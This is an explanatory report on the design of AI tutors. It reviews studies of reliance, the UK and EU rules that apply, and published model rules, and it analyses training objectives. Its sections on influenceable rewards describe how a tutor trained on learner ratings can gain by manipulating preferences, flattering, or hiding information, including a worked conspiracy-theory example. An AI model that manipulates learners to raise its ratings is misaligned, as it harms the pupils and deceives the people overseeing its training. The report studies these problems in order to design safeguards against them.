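*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial conducted with OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. Before and after the month, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and with a human, so they could say yes to both.

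Across all participants, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended heavily on the topic.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

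A month of daily use had almost no effect on people who kept to non-personal topics, so repetition alone did not cause the shift. The open-ended group is more worrying for tutor designers because its members' preference for AI rose nearly as much as the personal group's. Nobody told them to discuss their feelings, and only about 10% of their conversations were for emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Their drop in choosing a human was less certain, since it did not differ reliably from the non-personal group's.

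A tutor that stays on fractions resembles the non-personal condition, while one that will chat about anything after the homework is done resembles the open-ended one. Results were similar in the British trial, where people who discussed emotional matters scored higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 points in the fourth.

Some people are also more inclined to become dependent than others. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), summarizing an earlier paper on the trial with OpenAI, notes that participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start ended up more dependent on it. Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards, but people who share more feelings also receive more validation. They also measured stated preference, which may not match whom people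 actually turn to when they are upset.

### Judging news without the AI

Only one of the repeated-use studies tested whether people could still do a task alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) had 67 adults judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

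Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, entirely because people increasingly took fabricated items for real. But before using the chatbot in the last session, the same people were only 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the study, a difference that could be due to chance.

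The second comparison is better evidence of lasting skill because it followed a two-week break. It provides no evidence that participants had learned to spot false news, and only weak evidence that they had become worse at it. The sharper drop right after using the chatbot may reflect tiredness or a habit of waiting for the answer. Every participant used the AI, so the study cannot separate its effect from any effect of judging news for a month without it.

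The team also searched the conversations for particular phrases. Agreement with the AI, marked by phrases such as "you're right," rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, although the paper elsewhere gives the first figure as 20.9%. Independent reasoning, marked by phrases such as "I think" and "maybe," stayed near 7%. The measure is crude, since "I think you're right" contains a phrase from each list. Agreeing was also sensible, because the researchers had already removed every item that the AI misjudged. A person who learns over a month that a source is reliable has reason to agree with it more often, which is consistent with Hardwig's view.

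Participants' accounts of themselves are also hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues sorted all 67 participants into five types by how their answers to open questions changed. Eighteen grew more confident that the AI was teaching them, while the group as a whole showed no improvement. But the paper quotes one participant's admission of having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

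When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on fabricated items afterwards, without its help (a correlation of 0.29), but if anything slightly worse while using it. The study examined 21 such conversational habits, so one or two would probably look helpful by chance.

### From weeks to years

| Study | Randomly varied | Length | Conversations per person | Started → analyzed |
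|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | Personalization | Five days | 5, of 15–20 minutes | 1,107 → 992 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement, or no chatbot | Three weeks | 12, of 7–20 turns | 1,400 → 1,364 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory | Four weeks | 20, of 5–10 minutes | 2,028, of whom 89% finished |
| Rani and colleagues | Nothing | Four weeks | 3 sessions of 40 minutes | 105 → 67 |
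| Shi and colleagues | Topic, text or voice | Four weeks | 28, of at least 5 minutes | 2,539 → 981 |

The longest controlled study of how people's relationship with a chatbot develops seems to have lasted 12 weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a randomized trial by Skjuve and colleagues on intimacy and the sharing of personal information. Twelve weeks is about 2% of the time between a child's eighth and eighteenth birthdays. The chess experiment, which recorded how often students asked for help, ran for about as long. The Tennessee trial ran for two school years, but its main outcome was test scores.

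The gap is wider when measured in hours. Each participant in the British trial talked to the chatbot for a total of 100 to 200 minutes. A pupil who worked with a tutor for half an hour each school day would pass 200 minutes on the seventh day and reach 900 hours after ten years of 180 school days each.

Mitchell and colleagues explain that controlled studies stay short because participants have to turn up on schedule for weeks, and many stop. The trial with OpenAI analyzed only 39% of the people who enrolled, and *Talk2AI* kept 770 of 2,644 after four weekly sessions. People who find daily chatting tedious are probably the first to leave, whereas a pupil whose school requires a tutor can't leave. Those who remain know that researchers are reading their conversations, which may change how they behave.

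These trends can't simply be extended to longer periods. In the British trial, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, but most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The rise wasn't steady even within the month, and extending it at the same rate for a year would add about 100 points, the full length of the scale.

The effects of years of AI tutoring may be smaller than short studies suggest. Much of the appeal of a warm chatbot wore off within 20 sessions, and the effect of sycophancy on whom people would ask for advice stopped growing early. A pupil who is charmed by an AI tutor at first may likewise lose interest within a few months.

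Month-long trials may also miss effects that emerge over three years of use, just as a single session can miss effects that emerge over a month. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, the warm versions had not changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, whereas a month of regular use had raised such beliefs by about 5 points. Habits are a likely example of a slower effect because they tend to outlast the enjoyment that started them, so a boy who no longer finds his AI tutor interesting may still open it before he has read the question.

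Children also change over the years, much more than adults do in a four-week trial. A girl who adored her tutor at nine might distrust it at fourteen, as teenagers often distrust adults, and her earlier reliance then wouldn't help much in predicting her later judgment. Or she might already have a five-year habit of relying on the tutor when she starts forming political and moral views.

Evidence from schools may come soon. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted in March that no longitudinal study had shown how generative AI affects learning. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a framework for tracking learners over time, built with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that Tartu is also running a large randomized trial of a school AI app in Estonia.

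## Writing the requirements and choosing the training objective

The developer of an AI tutor has to write down how the tutor should behave and choose a *training objective*, the quantity that training adjusts the model to increase. The two can conflict. A written rule may require the tutor to hold back answers, while training on pupils' ratings makes it more likely to give them.

Published rules cover much of what a tutor does within a lesson, but limits on how far the tutor may change a learner over several years are much harder to find.

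### England's product standards

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) links many of the changes to a consultation with students and suspects that many tools now in schools do not yet comply. The standards are guidance, not law, but a school can write them into its contract with a supplier.

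The rules on cognitive development resemble the instructions that many AI tutors already have. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should first ask the pupil for a contribution, such as a first step or an explanation of what she understands so far. It should then offer hints and partial steps, followed by more detail, and give a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt." If the product has a writing or research mode that gives solutions more freely, switching to it should require some effort or a teacher's approval.

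The department does not define a genuine attempt. A pupil who types "7?" may have worked on the problem for five minutes or may have guessed. Most messages to Khanmigo in the Tennessee trial were about that short. A developer could count an attempt only if it includes a step that software can check or a sentence about where the pupil got stuck, though pupils would soon learn to produce these without a genuine attempt.

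Products should also report to teachers how often pupils ask the system to do their thinking and how often it does so. The department's examples of this include clicking a button for the full solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting an autocompletion that fills in most of the answer. Counting these actions would catch a pupil who copies a solution, but it would probably miss the boy who asks for an outline of his essay on the atomic bombs, since he writes every sentence himself. It would also miss some influence on opinions, since the autocomplete experiments shifted the views even of people who never accepted a suggestion.

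On emotional development, the department expects products not to imply that they have feelings or a personality. They should describe what the system does instead of saying "I think", and avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, except in a short role-play with a clear teaching purpose. They should not invite pupils to talk about personal matters. The month-long trials support the last rule fairly well, because people who kept to non-personal topics hardly changed in their willingness to take personal issues to an AI.

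The tutor should also have default time limits, including some that a pupil cannot bypass. When a pupil reaches one of these, the tutor should end the session and not start another until a teacher or administrator resets the limit. A teacher may override the limit but has to record why. The developer still has to choose the number of minutes. Most daily limits would allow a pupil to use the tutor for 30 minutes a day for ten years.

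The section on manipulation rules out flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, guilt, threats and pressure to keep up with classmates. It also rules out designing conversations to prolong use for engagement or revenue. That rule comes closest to restricting the training objective, because a company that trains a tutor to keep pupils chatting would break it.

Taken literally, the department's ban on "persuasive strategies" would prohibit supplying facts and evidence, which every teacher has to do and which was the most persuasive strategy in the political experiments. A ban limited to tactics like the ones on the department's list would still let a tutor slant its lessons through the order in which it presents true facts.

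No clause in the standards limits the cumulative belief shift that a tutor may cause. Under the two closest provisions, experts in child safety and educational development should monitor how the product affects learners, and the developer should publish a child-development impact plan with its outcome measures and review dates. The standards do not require those measures to include belief shift, but a developer could include it, and a school could make that a condition of purchase.

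The practical meaning of some of the rules is also not yet settled. The University of Oxford is developing an online guide to the standards with the department, and its *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in visual examples for the guide.

### What the model developers promise

Most companies that sell AI tutors build them on someone else's model, so the model developer's rules apply to anything the tutor's own instructions don't cover. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules, which let a business restrict what the model does, so a tutoring company can tell it to withhold answers.

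OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organized around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update adds default behavior to support that ability, along with guidance on how the model should use memories of past conversations to work out what a person wants.

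In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that call for stronger guardrails in risky conversations and for encouraging teenagers to seek support from people they trust offline. The announcement's mention of independent thinking comes from the head of the American Psychological Association, who wanted adults to supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, has a more specific test for dependence. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. That changes if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is not in her interest. Askell and colleagues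 also want Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views.

This test is close to the fourth part of the working standard and has the same weakness, which is that a person shaped by a tutor for years may endorse the result. It is also harder to apply to a child. A twelve-year-old who writes "just tell me" has not said she wants to improve, although her enrollment in the course suggests that somebody wants her to. A tutoring company can remove the doubt by stating in the system prompt that the user is a pupil and giving her age and the skills the course is meant to teach.

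Both documents describe what the companies intend. Askell and colleagues note that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. When OpenAI tested older models against the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Such tests score replies to prompts, so they cannot measure whether a pupil relies on her tutor more in May than she did in September.

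The written guidance is also weakest on difficult cases, where a tutor most needs it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A tutor faces such a case every evening when it has to decide whether to give a tired pupil another hint or the answer.

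### What the law requires

The Department for Education lists the main British laws that apply to AI tutors beside its standards. Data protection law requires a company to assess the risks before any high-risk use of personal data, which could include monitoring pupils for harmful content. Companies must also tell people about automated decisions and profiling. These duties matter for a tutor that keeps years of records on a child. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require products to be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination. Neither law mentions dependence, though a regulator might one day treat severe dependence as a safety problem.

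The Education Act 1996 was written long before AI tutors, but it comes closer to the question of belief. It forbids state-maintained schools in England from promoting partisan political views and requires them to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. These duties fall on the school, not the software company, so a school that buys a tutor needs a way to find out how the tutor handles politics.

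The European Union's AI Act classifies some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results are used only to guide the pupil's learning. A tutor that estimates a pupil's mastery and picks her next task is probably high-risk, but one that only answers questions may not be. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these duties, so providers have to check which already apply.

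The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits a weakness due to age, to distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a tutor that frightened children into buying lessons. It would be hard to apply to a tutor that shifted a class's views on strikes by a fifth of a standard deviation over three years, because neither the technique nor the harm would be easy to identify.

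### Why training on satisfaction can reward changing the learner

A developer who follows all these rules still has to choose what to train for. Satisfaction is an obvious candidate, because pupils can rate every lesson and a tutor that pupils hate will not teach them much. But a tutor can raise its ratings either by giving better lessons or by making pupils easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. It starts from a standard model called a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the AI, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a *reward function* that scores every step. Training searches for a *policy*, a way of choosing actions, that maximizes the average total score.

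The standard model has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each mental state the person could be in. The mental state, written *θ*, includes everything that affects how the person judges a step, including beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the world and *θ*. For example, a lesson that gives hints instead of answers might get a score of 3 from a pupil in September and 8 in March, because she has come to enjoy working things out.

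If *θ*₁ is the learner's mental state in the first lesson, *θ*₂ in the second, and so on, then training on her ratings amounts to maximizing

*R*(*θ*₁, lesson 1) + *R*(*θ*₂, lesson 2) + … + *R*(*θ*ₙ, lesson *n*).

The first lesson affects the later terms partly by changing what the learner knows and partly by changing what she wants. A point gained by changing her wants adds as much to the sum as a point gained by teaching her something.

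In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would initially score exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. The total is therefore −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores 0, the best policy by this measure over three or more steps is to convert him.

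We cannot tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong. If the conspiracy theories were difficult novels, Bob would be a pupil who hates the first one and ends up loving them. The arithmetic would be identical, but most people would call this education. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right objective. Somebody has to decide which influence is acceptable before training begins.

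This problem can arise even if the model has no plan to manipulate people, because training reinforces whatever raised the score. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

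A tutoring company that never trains a model can have the same problem. If it compares two system prompts, keeps the one with higher ratings, and does this forty times, it is also optimizing for ratings. Schools should therefore ask suppliers what measure they use to choose between versions, as well as how the underlying model was trained.

### Three tutors over two lessons

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of objective matters. In each of three hypothetical worlds, a different tutor teaches the same girl for two lessons. She rates each lesson from 1 to 10 and later takes an exam without help. The first tutor gives answers. The second gives hints, which she finds annoying at first and then begins to like. The third also gives answers, but keeps remarking on how tiring it is to work things out, until she wants easy help more than she did before.

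| Tutor | Lesson 1 rating | Lesson 2 rating | Total rating | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50 |
| Gives hints | 6 | 8 | 14 | 70 |
| Teaches her to want easy help | 9 | 10 | 19 | 45 |

The tutor that taught her to want easy help has the highest total rating, and the tutor that gave hints has the lowest. Ranking the tutors by exam results exactly reverses this order.

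A developer could penalize any change in what the learner wants, but this would also penalize a tutor for helping her learn to enjoy effort. Suppose that each type of help stays the same from one lesson to the next, so that a change in its rating reflects a change in her taste. Her taste changed by 0 points with the answers, 2 with the hints and 1 with the third, manipulative tutor. If the developer subtracts *k* rating points for each point of change, the totals become 18, 14 − 2*k* and 19 − *k*. For any *k* above 1, the tutor that gives answers has the highest total instead of the manipulative tutor, and the tutor that gives hints loses twice as many points as the manipulative one.

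### Planning for one lesson or for a year

Another possible remedy is to shorten the *horizon*, the period over which training adds up the score. An AI that gets no credit for later results has less incentive to change the learner now. Carroll and colleagues found that the horizon's length matters in three ways, not all of which favor a short horizon.

A system with a short horizon cannot learn to influence a pupil in ways that take longer than that horizon. This would prevent it from slowly making a pupil dependent, but also from teaching her a difficult concept over six weeks.

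Second, influence often lowers ratings at first and raises them later, so a system has less to gain from it over a short horizon. Suppose a change in the learner lowers the first lesson's rating by 3 points and raises every later one by half a point. Over *n* lessons, the net gain is 0.5 × (*n* − 1) − 3, which is positive from the eighth lesson on. Over a school year of 180 lessons, it is 86.5 points. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases with two mental states and one irreversible change. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the system could ever achieve without it, making the change always gives a higher total score over a long enough horizon.

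Third, a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. A sensational headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that counts only the click will keep choosing such headlines. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, a tutor that gives answers may please a pupil every evening until she fails a test. A longer horizon would count any lower ratings she gave afterwards, but she would lower them only if she blamed the tutor.

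In the three-tutor example, the tutor that teaches the girl to want easy help and the tutor that gives her answers both score 9 in the first lesson, while the tutor that gives hints scores 6. Training on one lesson at a time therefore removes the advantage of manipulating her into wanting easy help, but it still selects a tutor that does her homework.

### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgment counts. The table applies each one to the three tutors, assuming the girl's tastes would not have changed without a tutor. In that case, her original self would have rated each tutor's second lesson the same as its first.

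| Objective | What counts | Tutor it selects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her rating at the time of each lesson | Easy help, with 19 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her tastes at the end, applied to both lessons | Easy help, with 20 | Ignores any objection she had before the tutor changed her |
| Initial reward | Her tastes at the start, applied to both lessons | Answers and easy help tie at 18 | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
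| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have developed without the tutor | The same tie at 18 | Gives no credit for improving on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her ratings, but only for tutors that leave her tastes on their natural course | Answers | Rules out most teaching |
| Myopic reward | One lesson at a time | Answers and easy help tie at 9 in lesson 1 | Weakens the tutor and can still reward immediate harm |
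| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Hints, if the standard is the exam | Somebody has to choose and defend the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her must do at least as well as with no tutor | Possibly none | One version can veto a useful tutor |

If the AI relies on the learner's initial tastes, it gains nothing directly by changing them, but it can still change them as a side effect. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that goes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

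ParetoUD combines two conditions. *Unambiguous desirability* requires that every version of the person who could result from the AI's actions likes having the AI at least as much as not having it. Among the policies that pass, *Pareto efficiency* excludes any that could be improved for one version without making another worse off. The first condition guarantees that no version of the person loses, but it can leave having no tutor as the only option that passes. This happens if the girl who has learned to want easy help would rather have no tutor than one that gives hints, and a version of her that cares about the exam would rather have no tutor than one that gives answers.

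Carroll and colleagues suggest there may be no straightforward solution. In their deliberately simple examples, the designers know what every version of the person would want. Real designers know much less, which makes the choice harder. They name educational assistants as a case in which beneficial influence may be the product's main purpose, so an objective that avoids all influence would defeat it.

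### Ignoring one route to a higher score

*Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, are a more selective remedy. An action can raise the tutor's later scores through several causal routes. The designer excludes some of these routes, such as the one through the learner's preferences, and calculates the score as if the action had no effect through them. The tutor can still affect the learner's preferences, but training no longer rewards it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues group this approach with the natural-shifts objective because it scores each action using the preferences a person would have had anyway.

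With the three tutors, this removes the extra point that one tutor gained by teaching the girl to want easy help, so that tutor's second lesson now counts as 9. It also removes the two points that the hints gained as she came to like them. The totals become 18, 12 and 18. The designer would have to remove the points that come from a growing wish for easy help and keep those that come from a growing enjoyment of effort, but the method gives the designer no way to tell that the first change is bad and the second is good.

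The approach also requires predicting how this girl would have rated the second lesson if the first had not changed her. For a girl who has had the tutor since she was eight, there may be no reliable way to estimate what she would otherwise want at fourteen.

### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran start from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit the influence instead of trying to remove it. They would let a system improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, only within five constraints. The system should not set her short-term wants against her deeper values or increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. It should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, and she should be able to endorse the whole course of events at the end. The fifth constraint,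 *bounded influence*, is the most useful for tutors because it comes closest to a cap on cumulative belief shift.

Let *D*ₜ be the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences people would have on average with the AI and those they would have under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

*D*₀ + *D*₁ + … + *D*ₜ ≤ *B*, summed over the whole period, and *D*ₜ ≤ *δ* at every step.

They call *B* the influence budget and describe *δ* as a limit on the speed of change. As written, though, *δ* limits the size of the gap, because *D*ₜ is the whole distance from the baseline, not the amount added at that step. This is an advantage for a tutor. If the gap grows by 0.01 SD per lesson and *δ* is 0.2 SD, a limit on the change per lesson would never stop the drift, but a limit on the total gap would stop it at the twenty-first lesson.

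A shift also counts against the budget once for every lesson it lasts. A shift of 0.14 SD that disappears before the next lesson uses up 0.14 SD, and one that persists for 30 lessons uses up 4.2 SD. This suits tutoring, where persistent shifts matter most.

However, the formula compares averages, so it would show no influence if a tutor moved half of its pupils 0.3 SD to the left and the other half 0.3 SD to the right. A developer who applied the rule to a group of pupils would also need to check whether their views had become more spread out and whether particular kinds of pupil had moved.

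The choice of baseline matters most. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it could be a human tutor. In the three-tutor example, suppose a good human tutor would also have raised the girl's taste for hints from 6 to 8. The AI tutor that gives hints then has a gap of 0 and uses none of the budget, while the one that gives answers has a gap of 2 because it left her taste at 6. When the baseline was having no tutor, the same rise from 6 to 8 counted against the tutor that gives hints.

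But human tutors differ, and a developer who chose James Mill as the baseline could shape a child's values a great deal without exceeding the budget. The proposal also has the learner judge what happened by the preferences she ends up with, so the grown Emile would pass that test. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the thresholds or the baseline, and they have not tried the framework on real learners.

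### Training for unaided work, within limits

Under any of these proposals, the developer still has to say what a tutor is for. For most school subjects, the natural choice is what the learner can do without the tutor, which is a privileged reward in Carroll's terms. The training objective can still include ratings. If the developer adds *w* rating points for every exam mark, the totals in the example become 18 + 50*w* for answers, 14 + 70*w* for hints and 19 + 45*w* for easy help. Hints score highest whenever *w* is above 0.2, so the exam does not need to dominate the score.

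The score must come from unaided work, because work done with help can overestimate what a learner can do alone, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment. Training a tutor on homework that pupils complete with its help would reward it for doing more of the homework itself. Exams come too late and too rarely to guide thousands of separate replies, so a developer would also need to set short unaided problems soon after a lesson and again a week or more later.

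Using an exam as the only objective also creates the wrong incentives. A tutor could raise algebra marks by making pupils anxious, or while slanting every history lesson, and the marks would not reveal either. It is therefore better to make unaided performance the objective and treat the other requirements as limits. The developer then has to fix a slant in history before releasing the tutor, however good the marks are, whereas in a weighted total a large enough gain in algebra could offset the slant.

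### Turning the standard into requirements

Developers can draw both the training objective and the limits from the four-part working standard. Each part needs a rule for the tutor's behavior and a measure of its effect on learners, because a tutor that behaves well in every lesson may still not produce a good result after a year. Developers can test the tutor's behavior before release, but to measure its effects they need to compare its learners with similar learners who did not use it.

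The thresholds in the table below are illustrations, and no regulator or company has adopted them. The limit for unaided work is a loss of 0.1 SD, about the size of the gain from ordinary practice software. Even the pessimistic end of a developer's estimate should stay within that limit, since a small trial could easily find no loss by chance. If researchers assign pupils to groups individually, they need about 770 in each group to estimate the effect to within 0.1 SD either way. Assigning whole classrooms requires many more pupils, which is partly why the estimate from Sierra Leone was so imprecise.

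For belief shift on contested questions, the limit is also 0.1 SD, but measured after a year of use. Checking each lesson would not be enough. If 90% of a shift survives from one lesson to the next, each lesson could add only 0.01 SD before the total eventually exceeded the limit, and detecting an effect that small would take about 77,000 learners in each group. Measuring the accumulated shift after a year is much more practical, although by then the tutor will have influenced a year's worth of pupils.

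The percentages for the second and fourth parts are more arbitrary. A school might accept a lower figure for eight-year-olds than for sixteen-year-olds, and a religious community might want different questions in the test. Whatever the numbers are, the developer should publish them before seeing the results, because it is tempting to call a shift of 0.15 SD small afterwards.

| Part of the standard | Requirement for the tutor | Measure of its effect | Illustrative threshold |
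|---|---|---|---|
| The learner can do the work without the tutor | The course lists the steps that pupils must do themselves, and the tutor does not do these before a real attempt | Unaided exam, and the share of problems pupils skip when working alone, compared with a randomly chosen control group | The pessimistic end of the estimate is a loss smaller than 0.1 SD, and pupils skip at most 2 percentage points more problems |
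| The learner can give reasons and state the best objection | The tutor asks for the pupil's own reasons and an objection before it offers any | A short unaided answer, which teachers grade without knowing who used the tutor | At least 80% reach the standard for their age, and no smaller a share than in the control group |
| The learner changes her view with the evidence, not merely the wording | The tutor does not use a record of what has persuaded a pupil to choose its wording or order on contested questions | Views of pupils who receive the same facts in different wording or order, or different evidence; views after a year compared with a control group, including their spread | Wording or order shifts views by less than 0.1 SD, and a real difference in evidence by at least three times as much as wording; a year of use shifts views on contested questions by less than 0.1 SD |
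| The learner would accept the influence if she saw how it worked | The developer explains in plain language how the tutor chooses help, topics and their order, and which objective it used in training | Acceptance of that explanation among pupils, parents and pupils of the same age who have never used the tutor | At least 80% of each group accept it, and users are no more than 10 percentage points more accepting than non-users |

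## Giving help that decreases as the learner improves

A tutor preparing a pupil to work alone still has to decide, many times in each lesson, how much to help. If it solves an equation for her, she gets no practice, but without any help she may spend ten minutes stuck, learn nothing, and come to dislike algebra. Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied an earlier generation of tutoring software, named this problem the *assistance dilemma*.

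The *Assistance dilemma* page from LearnLab, a research center on the science of learning, connects the problem to a long dispute between supporters of direct instruction, who want more help, and supporters of discovery, who want less. LearnLab expects neither side to be right in general, and recommends finding the amount of help that best suits the particular goal and what the student already knows.

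A fully worked equation helps a pupil who has never seen one. Experiments with tutoring software have found that students learn more efficiently when they study some worked examples instead of only solving problems. But by the thirtieth equation of the same kind, another worked solution mostly saves her from having to remember the method, so the right amount of help decreases as she learns. *Scaffolding* is temporary help that makes a task possible, and *fading* is its planned withdrawal.

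### Hint abuse and gaming the system

Cognitive Tutors, the programs that Koedinger and Aleven studied, offer a series of hints on each step, and the last hint usually gives the answer. Some pupils click through the earlier hints without reading them, a habit known as *hint abuse*. Others guess rapidly until the program accepts an answer. Both are ways of *gaming the system*, or getting right answers by exploiting how the software works instead of learning the material. A pupil can do the same with an AI tutor by typing "idk" until the hints become specific enough to copy.

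By 2005, Cognitive Tutors were in hundreds of schools. They made pupils wait for the last hint, but there seems to have been no research at the time on whether the delay helped. Other developers tried to improve pupils' *metacognition*, their awareness of their own thinking, including whether they need help. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems* (Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues) reviews classroom experiments of this kind and considers effects on both pupils' habits and their knowledge of the subject. The distinction matters because a pupil could learn to use hints as intended and still learn no more algebra.

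Researchers also distinguish *instrumental* help-seeking, in which a student asks for just enough help to continue alone, from *executive* help-seeking, in which the student wants someone else to do the step. Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, looked for both kinds among adults playing the board games Connect Four and Othello. After making a first move alone, participants could consult GPT-5.5, which had access to the best move and would reveal it on request. They then solved similar puzzles without the model's help.

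People who thought aloud in the chat tended to do better on the later unaided puzzles (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). Unaided play also tended to be better when the model had explained the position (0.23) and worse when it had stated the next move (−0.24). However, nobody assigned participants to think aloud, so better players may have had more thoughts to report.

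*TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang et al., 2026) recorded what 480 students in two introductory programming courses did before and after each question they asked an AI tutor. In 46% of the intervals between questions, the student neither changed nor ran any code. The researchers then gave the tutor extra instructions that depended on what the student had just been doing. These idle intervals made up 21% of the total in an afternoon class with the instructions and 50% in a morning class without them. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two classes, so the instructions may not be the reason for the difference. More of the afternoon students finished the task (44% against 33%), but that difference could be due to chance.

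### Attempts and graded hints

Under England's product standards, pupils are already expected to attempt a problem before they get a full solution. Even a failed attempt gives them some practice and shows the tutor where they went wrong. People in the logic-puzzle experiment who worked longer before asking for help improved more, but the Berlin students did no better when they had to wait for the tutor.

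A student's effort is also a poor guide to how much help she needs. In the programming courses, 31 students asked the tutor for help before editing or running any code, and 97% finished the task. Another 21 tried longest before asking, running their code about four times on average, and only 67% finished. Barron and colleagues chose these groupings partly because completion rates differed between them, so the gap is probably exaggerated. The students who asked immediately may also have learned little, since they finished with the tutor's help. But the 21 had already tried and were still stuck, so telling them to try first would not have helped.

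A rule that pupils must attempt a problem before getting a hint is failing if their attempts get shorter over the weeks while their unaided scores stay flat. The pupils have probably learned how little they can type and still get a hint.

Once a pupil has made an attempt, the tutor can begin with the smallest hint likely to help. The programming tutor offered three levels of help: a guiding question, the relevant concept, and, for students who had kept trying without progress, an outline of the code with blanks. The table below adds a worked step at one end and no hints at the other. Its example is a pupil who has wrongly turned 4(*x* − 2) = 2*x* + 10 into 4*x* − 2 = 2*x* + 10.

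| Help level | What the tutor gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hints, only a mark when she has finished | "That answer isn't right." |
| 1 | A question | "What do you get if you put your answer back into the equation?" |
| 2 | The relevant idea | "The 4 multiplies everything inside the brackets." |
| 3 | Part of the step | "4(*x* − 2) = 4*x* − __" |
| 4 | The whole step | "4(*x* − 2) = 4*x* − 8, because 4 times 2 is 8. What would you do next?" |

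Small hints leave more of the work to the pupil, but they are slower, and questions alone won't teach her an idea that is new to her. If most pupils go straight to level 4, the top hint, either the lower hints are useless to them or level 4 is too easy to reach.

### Who decides when help comes

A pupil often knows she is stuck before the software can detect it. Pupils type nothing both when they are thinking hard and when they are looking out of the window, so a tutor that decides when to step in will sometimes interrupt a pupil who is thinking and ignore one who is distracted. But the chess students overused their help button even though they knew it slowed their progress.

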